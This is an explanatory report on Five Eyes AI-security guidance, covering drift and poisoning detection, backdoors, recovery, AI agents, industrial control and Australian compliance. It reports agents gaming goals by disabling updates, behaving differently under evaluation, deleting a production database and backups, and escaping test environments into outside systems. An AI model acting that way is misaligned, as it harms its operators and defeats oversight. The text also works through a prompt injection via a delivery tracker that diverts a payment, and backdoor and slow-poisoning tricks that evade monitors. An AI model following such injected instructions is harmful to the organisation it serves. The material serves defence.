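| Inputs | Repetitive queries from someone copying the model or refining an attack; data drift |
| Outputs | A change in the model's behaviour; private data in its answers |
| Intermediate states | The step at which an assistant began to follow a hidden instruction |
| Errors | Failed attempts to use a tool or load an altered file |
| Access to data and weights | Theft of the weights; an intruder preparing to poison the data |
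| Changes to architecture and settings | Tampering with the model; safeguards that somebody has switched off |

*Deploying* doesn't define "intermediate states". In an email assistant, the useful ones are the searches and tool calls between the request and the answer, which may be the best evidence of a prompt injection. In the bag scanner, the term could cover the output of every layer of the neural network. If that came to ten million four-byte numbers per picture, 5,000 pictures a day would add 200 gigabytes a day to the log. The museum should leave these numbers out, because nobody there could make sense of them. In the guidance on agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners acknowledge that much of what agents log is repetitive or superfluous, which makes the important parts harder to find. They recommend storage-efficient logging but don't explain which information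 an organisation can safely discard.

An organisation needs a baseline, a record of normal activity, to notice anything unusual in a log. Over a few months, the museum might find that the scanner checks 2,000 to 3,000 bags a day, that about one bag in 200 sets off an alarm, and that only the backup program opens the weight file, at two in the morning. If a technician's account opens the file at three in the afternoon, monitoring software can raise an alert even though the password was correct. *Deploying* recommends user and entity behaviour analytics, which keeps such a baseline for each person and device.

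A baseline can also be wrong from the start. If an intruder was already copying files every night when the museum began recording, the software will treat the copying as normal. A baseline recorded in the quiet months will also produce many false alerts during the school holidays, and staff who get too many will stop reading them.

### Drift, attack and the speed of change

Data drift, in which live data come to differ from the training data, can happen without an attacker. For example, visitors might start carrying smaller bags, and a scanner trained on large ones might make more mistakes. In *AI Data Security*, the NSA and its partners call drift natural and expected but warn that small losses of accuracy can grow until they are difficult to correct.

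The agencies also offer a rule of thumb for distinguishing drift from an attack. Gradual change is more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want a large effect quickly. The agencies' own examples of drift don't fit this rule very well. A data field's switch from miles to kilometres, or a merger that changes which employees open which files, can happen overnight without any attacker. In the more careful 2023 guidelines, the UK National Cyber Security Centre and its partners asked providers to watch for "sudden and gradual changes" without linking either kind to a particular cause.

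To measure drift, the NSA and its partners recommend statistical methods that compare distributions, but they don't name one. A common choice is the population stability index (PSI). The museum sorts its training pictures and its recent pictures into the same categories. If p is a category's share of the training pictures and q is its share of the recent ones, then

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q),

where Σ means adding up the results for all categories. The two factors always have the same sign, so no term is negative and changes in different categories can't cancel out.

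| Type of bag | Training share, p | Live share, q | (p − q) ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.022 |
| Handbag | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Shopping bag | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.041 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.063 |

Whether 0.063 is a lot depends partly on the number of pictures. Even if visitors' habits hadn't changed, a sample of 40 bags would give an index of about 0.05 on average by chance, while a sample of 4,000 would give about 0.0005. The museum can therefore ignore 0.063 on a quiet morning, but over a busy week it indicates a real change, though not necessarily a harmful one.

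### Attacks that the index misses

A backdoor with a rare trigger leaves the index almost unchanged. Suppose 10,000 bags pass through the scanner in exactly the same proportions as in the training data, so the index is zero. An attacker then brings a backpack containing a knife and bearing the sticker that makes the model miss it. The index rises to about 0.00000001. Even if a hundred people brought the sticker, the change in the index would depend only on their choice of bag, because stickers aren't one of the categories. Counting alarms wouldn't help either, since the attacker's bag, like nearly all the others, doesn't cause one.

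The rule of thumb can also miss slow poisoning. Suppose an attacker adds mislabeled pictures of shopping bags to the data that the museum collects for retraining. Over ten months, this raises the share of shopping bags from 20% to 30%, one percentage point a month, and lowers the share of backpacks by the same amount. If the museum compares each month with the previous one, the index never exceeds 0.0007. If it compares them with the original training data, the index eventually reaches 0.063, so the original should always be one of the reference points. But because the change is gradual, it is probably drift by the agencies' rule. Their remedy for drift is to retrain regularly on the latest data, which here includes the attacker's pictures.

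*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines a similar problem in malware detection. It considers a company that uses one model to classify programs as harmless or malicious and another to find programs that no longer resemble the training data. The company adds the most unusual programs to the training set and retrains both models. An attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs and uploads them to a platform where the company gets its samples. The company correctly labels them as harmless. If they look unusual enough, the second model selects them for retraining, and the classifier may learn to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software. The attacker can then put the same trigger in malware.

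The malware also has to avoid looking unusual, or a human analyst will examine it. Yang and colleagues found that some attacks that fool the classifier work poorly against the drift detector, so the detector provides some protection. Their experiment favored the attacker in one respect, because every program added for retraining was poisoned, whereas a real company would add many innocent programs too.

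Drift alarms may also come at the wrong moments. *Online AutoML* (2026) describes poisoning experiments on data from networks of connected devices, with a detector that monitors a model's errors. When the attack swapped labels, none of the alarms coincided with a poisoned sample. In one test that added noise instead, at a poisoning rate of 40%, only one of 24 alarms did. An operator who investigated only the samples that set off an alarm would have found almost none of the poisoned ones. These counts probably understate the detector's usefulness, though, because an alarm that comes slightly late can still be useful.

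Delayed labels make the problem worse, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains for fraud detection. A bank may not learn for months that a payment was fraudulent, and by then it may already have trained its next model on wrong labels. Fraudsters can also imitate honest customers so well that the distribution of payments stays the same while the model misses more fraud. The paper concludes that monitoring alone can't solve these problems.

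The museum can do better with a fixed set of test pictures that two people have labelled and signed. If it runs the scanner on them every week, visitors' changing habits can't affect the result, so a different result means that the model, its software or its settings have changed. If the score falls after retraining, the new training data is the likely cause. Like other tests, this will usually miss a backdoor, but it can reveal damage too gradual to show up in the speed of change. The scanner should also not retrain itself between tests. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles* include a separate principle on the risks of such continual learning.

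### Going back to a version from before the attack

If an update causes problems or an attacker compromises the system, *Deploying* recommends returning to the last known good state. Identifying that state is the difficult part. Suppose the museum retrains its scanner on the first of every month and keeps the last three versions. An attacker starts adding poisoned pictures to the training data on 10 March, and in September a guard notices that the scanner misses a certain kind of knife. The museum trained all three saved versions, from July, August and September, on poisoned pictures. It needs the 1 March version, and a copy of that day's training data to build a clean new model.

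An organisation should keep some old backups as well as recent ones. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's general advice is to keep backups that are "recent, tested, and protected". After a ransomware attack, where criminals encrypt an organisation's files, a recent backup is best because the organisation loses less work. After slow poisoning, however, the most recent backups are the most likely to contain the poison. Ten years of monthly versions of a 100-megabyte model would take up only 12 gigabytes. The training pictures need more space, and the museum may not have the right to keep them that long.

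The museum needs logs to work out that the attack began on 10 March. An intruder will want to delete them, so the NSA and its partners recommend immutable backup storage, which nobody can alter, especially for log data. The guidance on agents adds that agents should have no write access to logs, and that a person should review every request to delete them. The museum also has to keep its logs long enough. In this example, logs that went back only 90 days would start in June, after the attack began.

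*Deploying* also gives advice that could make recovery harder. It recommends irretrievably deleting components such as "training and validation models or cryptographic keys" at the end of any process that exposes them. An organisation that applied this to everything would have nothing to restore. The sensible reading is that organisations should delete temporary working copies and keep the approved versions in protected storage, but the agencies should have made this clear.

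The museum can't recover alone if the supplier trained the original model, so its incident plan should include the supplier. The plan should specify who may switch the scanner off, which old versions the supplier keeps, and how quickly the supplier must warn its customers about a problem found elsewhere. The UK National Cyber Security Centre and its partners ask for offline backups of critical resources, staff trained for AI incidents, and plans that cover different scenarios. They also want providers to give customers high-quality audit logs at no extra charge. This helps small customers most, because they would be the first to go without logs if they had to pay.

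### Privacy and cost

A complete log of inputs is useful in an investigation, but it also contains private information. The scanner's log would show what thousands of visitors carry in their bags, including their medicines. A chatbot's log might contain a manager's questions about how to dismiss a particular employee. The 2023 guidelines advise providers to log inputs "in line with privacy and data protection requirements" and to treat the logs as sensitive data. *Deploying* recommends encrypting logs but sets no limit on what to collect or how long to keep it.

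Some monitoring doesn't need the full inputs. To calculate the PSI, the museum only has to count the bags of each type, and it can keep those counts for years without keeping the pictures. It could delete ordinary pictures after 30 days and keep only the ones that set off an alarm. But if somebody then discovers a backdoor in September, the museum can't look up who brought a bag with that sticker in March. A museum might reasonably accept this limitation, though it might be unacceptable for an airport.

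Immutable logs also cause a problem when a person has a legal right to have their data deleted. One solution is to encrypt each day's or each person's entries with a separate key, and destroy that key when the entries must be deleted. The log stays unchanged, but nobody can read those entries. The keys need the same care as the logs, because an intruder who destroys a key makes the evidence in those entries unreadable. *AI Data Security* recommends a similar method, cryptographic erase, for drives that an organisation wants to reuse or discard.

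Few small organisations could afford to do everything in *Deploying*, and the Australian Signals Directorate announced even *Engaging* as advice for medium-sized businesses and large organisations. In January 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and an Australian small business association published a guide for small businesses. According to NCSC-NZ (2026), it covers applications such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and focuses on data leaks, unreliable or manipulated answers, and supply chain weaknesses. The supplier of such a service runs the server and has to secure it, but the customer still has to protect its own accounts and control what its staff type in.

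A small museum that runs its own scanner should probably start with the measures that also protect its other systems: prompt patches, security keys for administrators, a short allow list and an offline backup. The fixed test pictures should come next, because they take a few days to set up and very little work after that. Behaviour analytics can wait until somebody has time to read the alerts.

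## AI agents and AI in industrial control systems

An AI agent acts on its own answers, so a successful attack on it produces an action, such as a payment, a deleted file or a changed password. A guard can still open a bag after somebody fools the museum's scanner, but if somebody fools an agent that pays the museum's suppliers, the money may be gone before anyone looks.

In their guidance on agents, published on 1 May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an agent as a language model connected to tools, outside data, a memory and a planning workflow. The user gives it a goal, often a vague one, and it works out the steps. Some agents can also create other agents to do part of the job. An attacker can try to get in through any of an agent's components. For example, a false note in the agent's memory could affect tasks it starts weeks later.

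### Five groups of risk

The agencies divide the risks into five groups and illustrate each with a hypothetical scenario.

| Group | What goes wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals its identity | An attacker uses a procurement agent's access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions only at start-up, or agents share a poorly divided network | An attacker who controls a support agent's scheduling tool reaches customer accounts, then billing and refunds |
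| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or follows a harmful request | An agent that installs patches also deletes the firewall logs because an insider asks it to |
| Structure | Errors and attacks spread between connected agents and tools | Overloaded agents pass on invented results, and one of them picks up a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which step caused the result | Several agents together make a wrong payment, and their separate logs don't show where the error began |

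The groups of risks overlap. For example, the patching agent can delete the firewall logs because it has write access to the whole file system and doesn't check whether the person asking belongs to the IT department. The agencies classify this as a behaviour risk, but narrower permissions would prevent it.

In the agencies' other example of a behaviour risk, which is harder to prevent, an agent with the goal of keeping a server running as much as possible might switch off security updates because they require restarts. This is called specification gaming, and it can happen without an attacker. The owner could forbid the agent to change the update settings, but only if they anticipated that shortcut. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so good test results are weaker evidence than they seem.

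Structural risks include sponge attacks, in which an attacker overloads an agent with inputs that use as much computing power or memory as possible. Agents are especially vulnerable because many reread everything so far at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a task with n steps makes the model read 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total. That is 210,000 tokens for 20 steps and 820,000 for 40, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the number of tokens read.

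The five countries published separate joint guidance in October 2026 on attacks that consume an organisation's AI tokens. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes two forms. One uses up the organisation's token allowance so that its staff can't use the AI, and the other, "denial-of-wallet", runs up its costs. The agencies recommend watching for unusual peaks in token use, which can also be a sign of data theft.

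### How a procurement agent pays a thief

The agencies' procurement scenario is only a paragraph long, so the details here are invented. Suppose a museum uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid constant requests for permission, the museum gives the agent access to the accounts, the email system and all the contracts, and reviews this access only once, on the first day. The agent uses a few outside tools. One tracks deliveries, and nobody worries about it because it only reports where parcels are.

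Over the next few months, other agents come to depend on the procurement agent. For instance, the bookkeeping agent treats every payment the procurement agent approves as correct.

An attacker then breaks into the company that runs the delivery tracker. When the agent next checks on an order of display cases, the tracker returns a message that the cases have arrived, that the supplier has a new bank account, and that the agent should update the contract and release the £48,000 due. The message becomes part of the model's prompt, just as a hostile email would. The agent changes the account number in the contract and approves the payment, and the bookkeeping agent records it.

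The attacker had no access to the museum's accounts, but the agent did, and the attacker got the agent to use that access. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with fewer rights manipulates into using its rights for them.

The payment system's log shows that the procurement agent used valid credentials to pay a known supplier the amount in the contract. An auditor who compares the payment with the contract will find that they match, because the agent changed the contract before making the payment. The museum will probably discover the theft when the real supplier asks for its money.

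An attacker can also bypass the model by stealing the secret key the agent uses to log in to other systems. The attacker's actions would also look legitimate in the log. The agencies warn that stealing the key is easier when several agents share it or it never changes.

### The same attack against the recommended controls

The agencies recommend four main controls against such attacks. They work quite differently against a hostile reply and a stolen key.

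| Control | Against the tracker's hostile reply | Against a stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | Doesn't stop it, but shows which agent acted | Limits the thief to one agent's access |
| Short-lived credentials | Don't stop it, because the agent can get a new one | Usually stop it once the credential expires |
| Permission check at each call | Stops it if the rules cover more than identity | Stops requests that break the rules |
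| Human approval | Stops it if the approver checks the new account | Stops it on the same condition |

A separate identity means each agent has its own cryptographic key or certificate, and the museum keeps a registry of all its agents. Other systems refuse any agent not in the registry. If someone steals a key, the museum can cancel it without stopping the other agents. But identity checks don't stop the attack through the delivery tracker, because the genuine procurement agent makes the request.

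Agents with separate identities can also divide the work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest distinct roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with strict controls on what passes between them. The museum could have one agent read the tracker's replies and another make payments. If the first agent can pass on only a delivery date and a yes or no, the attack fails because there is no field for the new account number. If it can pass on free text, that text may include the attacker's instructions, and the second agent may follow them.

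Just-in-time credentials expire after one task, so a thief who copies one can't use it later. They help less against the hostile reply, because the agent will request a credential for a payment that looks like part of its job.

The agencies also want a central system to check every request when the agent makes it, rather than rely on a decision made at start-up. The attack would still succeed if the system's rule lets the procurement agent edit contracts, but the system would block the edit if only a person in the finance department may change a supplier's bank account. In their appendix, the agencies recommend limiting access to the exact resources, operations and times that a task needs, which points towards the second kind of rule.

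If the agent gets past these checks, human approval is the last chance to stop the payment. The approver needs to see the old and new account numbers, taken directly from the payment system, and should phone the supplier on a number the museum already had. A person who sees only the agent's summary, "routine payment to known supplier", will probably click "approve". The museum should also limit the daily total, because if only payments above £5,000 need approval, the attacker can ask for ten payments of £4,800.

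The agencies rightly insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Otherwise the agent could skip approval for a payment because it read in the tracker's reply that none was needed.

The agencies' advice on actions with moderate stakes is less convincing. They suggest having several agents approve such actions together, but agents that run on the same model and read the same reply from the tracker will probably make the same mistake. The agencies themselves warn elsewhere in the guidance that a compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms.

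### Practices from design to daily use

The guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices, which the agencies group into design, development, deployment and operation. The first two groups are mainly for developers and vendors, but a museum that buys a finished agent can still use them to choose questions for the vendor, such as whether staff can interrupt the agent mid-task.

The agencies recommend running the same test many times during development, because an agent can respond differently to identical instructions. If an agent does something dangerous in 1% of runs, a single test will probably miss it, but 100 independent tests have a 63% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The tests should also vary the agent's tools, how much autonomy it has, and whether other agents are present.

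AI agents choose tools partly by their descriptions, and the agencies note that agents more often choose tools with persuasive ones. A criminal could therefore publish a bad currency converter and describe it as the most accurate one available. Attackers can also give a malicious tool nearly the same name as a legitimate one. The agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions, with descriptions in a standard, neutral format. This costs little and would protect most organisations, though it would not stop attacks that use an approved tool.

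The agencies advise giving an agent little access and autonomy at first and more as experience accumulates. The museum's agent might spend three months only drafting payments, which would show how often a person has to correct it. Organisations should be ready to reduce its autonomy again after failures. By default, the agent should stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain.

Once an agent is running, the agencies want monitoring software to compare what it reports doing with what it does. If the agent reports that it is checking an invoice while it opens the personnel files, the software should raise an alert or pause the agent. The agencies also recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it got from them. After the theft, an investigator could then find the tracker's reply in the records just before the change of bank account.

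An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it uses agents. Most are ordinary security measures, including strong authentication, least privilege and a tested plan for incidents. Messages between components should carry proof that they are unaltered and recent, so that an attacker can't record a genuine payment order and send it again.

The agencies make it a prerequisite that organisations use only components that the owner "fully understands", but they also describe agents' decision-making as opaque. Read literally, this prerequisite would rule out every agent that uses a language model. The agencies presumably mean that the owner should know what a component can access and what actions it can trigger, which is a reasonable demand.

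The agencies don't rank these practices, which is unfortunate for organizations that can't adopt all of them. Restricting permissions would be a sensible first step, because it limits the damage from an attacker, a mistake or a badly chosen goal.

### Only low-risk tasks

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering whether a simpler solution would work, or whether a repetitive task is needed at all.

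The agencies don't define "low-risk", but they recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The risk depends on the agent's access as much as its task. The registrar's assistant only summarises email, but to do that well it needs her whole mailbox, which contains insurance values and shipping dates. Under this rule, the museum shouldn't use the assistant on her mailbox, and it certainly shouldn't let an agent approve payments.

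The rule fits badly with the rest of the document. The agencies note that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure, then describe controls for high-stakes actions, which no organisation that followed the rule would need. In the conclusion, they soften the rule and tell organisations to begin with low-risk tasks. Perhaps they expect many readers to ignore the strict version and want to give them some protection anyway. They should have said more clearly when an organisation may go beyond low-risk tasks.

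Many organisations are already expanding their use of agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of all respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

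The survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026, starting three days after the guidance appeared, so it can't show whether anyone followed it. It also doesn't measure how risky the tasks were, but IT and software engineering are not obviously low-risk. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* mentions coding assistants that can change a company's software and IT agents that can change user accounts.

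An accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses, shows what such access can lead to. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May an agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the company's entire production database and its backups. No attacker was involved. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking. The agencies recommend requiring human approval before an agent deletes critical records and limiting its permissions to the task. Either measure would have helped a great deal. The company also needed a backup that the agent couldn't reach.

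IT Brew also cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one damaging incident with an agent. That figure covers incidents ranging from exposed data to disrupted work, so it is a poor measure of how serious a typical incident was.

### The laboratories' incidents and Australia's notice

AI laboratories have also had trouble controlling their own agents. Carlson (2026) writes in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* that agents in training or evaluation entered other organisations' systems, altered a database and accessed Australia's Medicare statistics service. The Hacker News reports in *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) that nobody found patient records among the files there.

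These incidents are imperfect evidence about ordinary use, because a laboratory may deliberately test an agent's most dangerous abilities with fewer safeguards. The museum's procurement agent has an easier job and should have more restrictions. But the incidents still support the agencies' advice to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, because they involved developers who know their models better than any customer does.

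In October, three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for laboratories whose agents act without instruction during training or evaluation. The practices range from detecting the activity to notifying the government (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that they leave the victims exposed. The May guidance on agent identity wouldn't help such victims much either, because it mainly covers agents inside an organisation's own systems, and a victim's registry can't show whose agent has broken in from outside.

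On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about one of the first such incidents, in which OpenAI's models left their test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. The directorate notes that OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the test didn't reflect normal use. It still treats the incident as a sign of what advanced agents will be able to do.

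The notice is surprisingly positive about agents. The directorate thinks they could become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders" and encourages organisations to keep exploring them. It recommends eight measures:

- minimal permissions
- human approval for high-impact actions
- continuous monitoring
- logging and auditing
- regular adversarial testing
- checks on outside tools
- gradual deployment
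- isolation of agents from each other and from other systems

All eight were already in the May guidance, to which the notice refers readers, but the notice omits the strict rule about low-risk tasks. The directorate instead advises beginning with "lower-risk use cases" and expanding from there. It would be hard to recommend agents for cyber defence under the strict rule, because an agent that defends a network has to read sensitive logs and is much more useful if it can also block accounts or disconnect computers. An attacker who fooled it could have it lock out the museum's own administrators.

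A defending agent could safely start by reading logs and proposing actions for a person to approve. It could later block a single account by itself, because staff can undo that in a minute. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) similarly wants people to be able to review agents' actions and reverse them where necessary, and it warns organisations not to assume that agents will always behave as intended. It has since published separate guidance on the harness, the software around an agent's model (*ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*).

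### AI next to pumps and turbines

Operational technology (OT) controls physical equipment, such as the machinery in a factory or waterworks. Its actions often cannot be reversed. For example, restoring a backup does not repair a burst pipe. In their December 2025 principles, CISA and its partners use "safety" only for physical safety, as distinct from the security of data and computers.

The joint guidance on AI in industrial control systems sets out four principles. Operators should understand AI's risks, decide whether their plant needs it, establish who is responsible for it, and build in oversight and a way for the system to fail safely. The principles cover agents and language models as well as the simpler predictive models that are more common near machinery.

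The agencies group uses of AI by level of the Purdue model, which numbers the parts of an industrial network from 0 (sensors and valves) to 5 (the company's office network). Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, where they might detect a worn bearing. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology, because it can hallucinate.

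Under the second principle, operators should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. The agencies illustrate this with a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and its data collection may use no more than 80% of the network's capacity.

This is a helpful model for a business case, but it has two gaps. The only risk the agencies name is that the company might replace equipment too early. A missed failure would be much worse, because the generator would stop without warning and staff might have skipped an inspection that would have found the fault. The company also sets exact limits for downtime, cost and network use, but requires only that false alarms be "rare".

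Some operators will get AI without choosing it, because suppliers now build it into equipment. This AI sometimes needs an internet connection. CISA and its partners advise operators to find out what AI a product contains, ask whether it can work without the supplier's cloud, and keep the ability to switch AI features off. They also want suppliers to warn customers if the suppliers discover that the AI can give bad advice.

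### False alarms and drift in a plant

The false alarm rate matters because real faults are rare. Suppose a model checks each of a water company's 200 pumps every day, or 73,000 checks a year, and 20 of those checks are of a pump that is about to fail. The model detects 90% of the faults and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of the other checks.

| False alarm rate | Real faults detected | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real |
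|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | 730 | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 18 | 73 | 20% |
| 0.01% | 18 | 7 | 71% |

A model that is right in 99% of checks on healthy pumps would therefore give the staff two false alarms a day, and only one alarm in about 40 would be real. After a few months they would probably stop hurrying to the pump. The agencies ask operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones, as in the table. They also warn that false alarms distract operators, cause unnecessary shutdowns and can lead to further human error. A less sensitive model would give fewer false alarms, but it would usually miss more of the 20 faults.

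Drift can make both kinds of error more frequent. If the company installs new pumps that vibrate more, a model trained on the old ones may report faults in all the new ones. If the company runs the old pumps more slowly, a real fault may produce too little vibration for the model to detect. The agencies therefore want operators to monitor models for drift and keep updating them with new data.

Regular model updates can be dangerous in a plant. A bearing wears out slowly, so its vibration rises slightly every month, and a model retrained every month may learn to treat each new level as normal. The agencies recommend fixed safe operating limits for devices, and the company should set one for vibration that retraining cannot change. The agencies add that as operators gain experience, software safety thresholds can move from fixed values towards detecting anomalies. Keeping the fixed values as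 well would be safer, because they catch the slow faults that a retrained model may learn to ignore.

### Human control and a way back

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI and the AI has no permanent connection back. Suppose the pump model runs on the company's office network and receives a copy of the readings through a one-way link. An attacker who takes over the model can produce false maintenance advice but can't open a valve. The copied data still needs protection, because it could help an attacker plan a more precise attack on the plant.

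This design works for a model that gives advice, but a model that controls equipment directly needs a connection into the plant. The agencies tell operators to limit such control when no human is in the loop, warning that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

Suppose a waterworks uses AI to choose the dose of chlorine. In the cautious version, the model recommends a dose and an operator approves it through the plant's normal change procedure. If the company lets the model set the dose itself, an ordinary controller should reject anything outside a fixed range, and a separate sensor further down the pipe should measure the result. If the sensor shows the wrong chlorine level, the plant returns to its old automatic dosing and alerts the operator. The agencies recommend both safety thresholds and alternative sensors as points at which a person can intervene.

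A person can't approve every decision in a process that needs a response within a tenth of a second. For such processes, the company can leave direct control to ordinary automation and use AI only to suggest settings in advance. The agencies point out that AI may also be too slow for the strict timing of some equipment.

CISA and its partners also recommend that operators decide in advance on thresholds of accuracy and safety below which the plant goes back to traditional automation or manual operation. Each new AI system creates new ways for the plant to fail, so the existing safety procedures have to explain how staff can bypass or replace the system. Switching everything off is not always safe, because a waterworks that stops its pumps may leave a hospital without water.

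A manual fallback needs people who can still operate the plant by hand. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose this skill, and they recommend training teams to check the AI's output against other sensors and even their own senses. An experienced operator, for example, may hear that a pump is failing. A company could run its plant without AI for one shift a month to keep staff in practice and test the fallback. This would also prepare a plant that depends on a cloud service for losing its AI because the company has used up its monthly allowance. The joint guidance on token use tells operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual fallbacks ready in case AI becomes unavailable, ExecutiveGov reports.

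## How the advice becomes a requirement, and who follows it

Ignoring the joint publications does not in itself break any law. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, the NSA and its partners write that their practices "may not be applicable to all environments" and that readers should adapt them to their own uses and threats. They also provide the text "as is", without guarantee. The 2023 guidelines, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2023) also published, contain the same caveat that not everything in them will apply directly to every organisation.

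This leaves much to the reader's judgment. The museum could decide that two-person control is excessive for a bag scanner, and the agencies would probably agree. But it could also decide the same about changing the factory password, and the joint texts give no one the power to object.

The advice becomes binding only when somebody with power over an organisation adopts it. A government can put it in the security manual for its departments, and a customer can put it in a contract. A standards body can turn it into a standard that contracts and laws refer to, and a regulator can use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care. The organisation must then follow the adopted version, which may differ from the joint text.

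### Australia's numbered controls

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) also writes the *Information security manual* (ISM), a long list of numbered security controls. One chapter, *Guidelines for software development* (2026), has a section on AI. Many of the manual's AI controls resemble advice in the joint texts.

| Advice | A joint text that contains it | ISM control | Added to the ISM |
|---|---|---|---|
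| Store models in a format that can't run code | Supply chain guidance, March 2026 | ISM-2072 | September 2025 |
| Keep a model's output to a minimum | *Deploying*, April 2024 | ISM-2085, which bans exact confidence scores | December 2025 |
| Check where training data came from and whether it has changed | *AI Data Security*, May 2025 | ISM-2087 | December 2025 |
| Have a person approve high-impact actions | Guidance on agents, May 2026 | ISM-2113 | June 2026 |
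| Give each agent its own identity and keep a register of agents | Guidance on agents, May 2026 | ISM-2133 to ISM-2135 | September 2026 |
| Give agents only the access they need | Guidance on agents, May 2026 | ISM-2156 and ISM-2157 | September 2026 |

At least one national rule came before the joint text. The Australian Signals Directorate's *September 2025 changes* (2025) introduced the control on file formats a month before the Australians published their supply chain guidance, and six months before seven other agencies signed that guidance. The Australians may well have carried some of their national rules into the joint advice.

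The controls have also become more specific. Until December 2025, one control was for developers to deal with the ten risks on a list by OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The Australian Cyber Security Centre replaced it with several narrower ones. An assessor can check whether a model file is in a safe format much more easily than whether a developer has dealt with ten broad risks.

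The chapter's reading list includes five of the joint texts: the 2023 guidelines, *Engaging*, *Deploying*, *AI Data Security* and the supply chain guidance. It omits the guidance on agents, although the new controls on agents are very similar to it. The list is only for further reading, so it doesn't make the joint texts themselves compulsory.

The strictest advice on agents, which limits them to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, did not become a control in the Australian Signals Directorate's *September 2026 changes* (2026). The document instead calls for human approval before an AI application carries out "sensitive or high-impact actions", which implies that some applications will be asked to take such actions. The directorate marks its controls on agents' tools and permissions as applicable to every kind of government system, up to TOP SECRET.

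According to *What is the ISM*, by the security company Cybernion, the June 2026 edition of the ISM added a control for classified systems that disables an AI model's direct access to external data.

### What a department has to do

The manual is not law either. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Using the cyber security framework* (2026) says organisations only have to comply if legislation or a lawful direction compels them. For most federal departments and agencies, the pressure to comply comes from a government policy, the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF). *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated*, by the law firm Mallesons, says the PSPF is mandatory for "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", of which there were 102 in June 2025. Government companies and other corporate bodies only have to treat it as better practice.

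Since July 2025, the PSPF has required these departments to put AI through the same authorisation process as other technology. If a department wants the museum's bag scanner for its own lobby, its staff describe the system, choose controls from the manual, adapt them to the scanner and put them in place. An assessor checks whether the controls work, and the department's chief information security officer then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

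The officer can approve the scanner, approve it for a limited time or with fewer functions, or refuse it. The officer can also withdraw approval later if the risk becomes unacceptable. The advice has much more force here than in the joint texts because a supplier that can't satisfy the officer may lose the sale.

But the process still allows a lot of discretion. The department selects and adapts the controls, and for anything below TOP SECRET it can use its own assessors. The officer works for the organisation that wants the scanner and may accept the risk of a missing control. The head of ASD makes the decision only for TOP SECRET systems.

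The government can also prohibit a product. In February 2025, the Department of Home Affairs directed these entities to remove DeepSeek's products and block their use, and the PSPF makes such directions binding. A ban is easier to enforce than a list of controls, but it doesn't make the AI that departments keep any more secure.

The Department of Home Affairs revises the framework every year. The *PSPF Annual Release* (Department of Home Affairs, 2026) dates the current version to 1 July 2026 and lists training on the use of AI among the additions.

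### Contracts with suppliers

A company that sells to the Australian government may have to follow the manual too. Mallesons writes that suppliers must apply the relevant PSPF controls when a contract or direction requires it, and that government tenders increasingly name the manual as a minimum standard. If the scanner's supplier breaks such a clause, the department can use any remedies the contract provides.

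The museum could benefit without any bargaining power of its own. If the supplier changes its file format to win the government contract, it will probably sell the museum the same version, because maintaining two would cost more. Features that are expensive to run, such as detailed logging, might still go only to the customer that demanded them.

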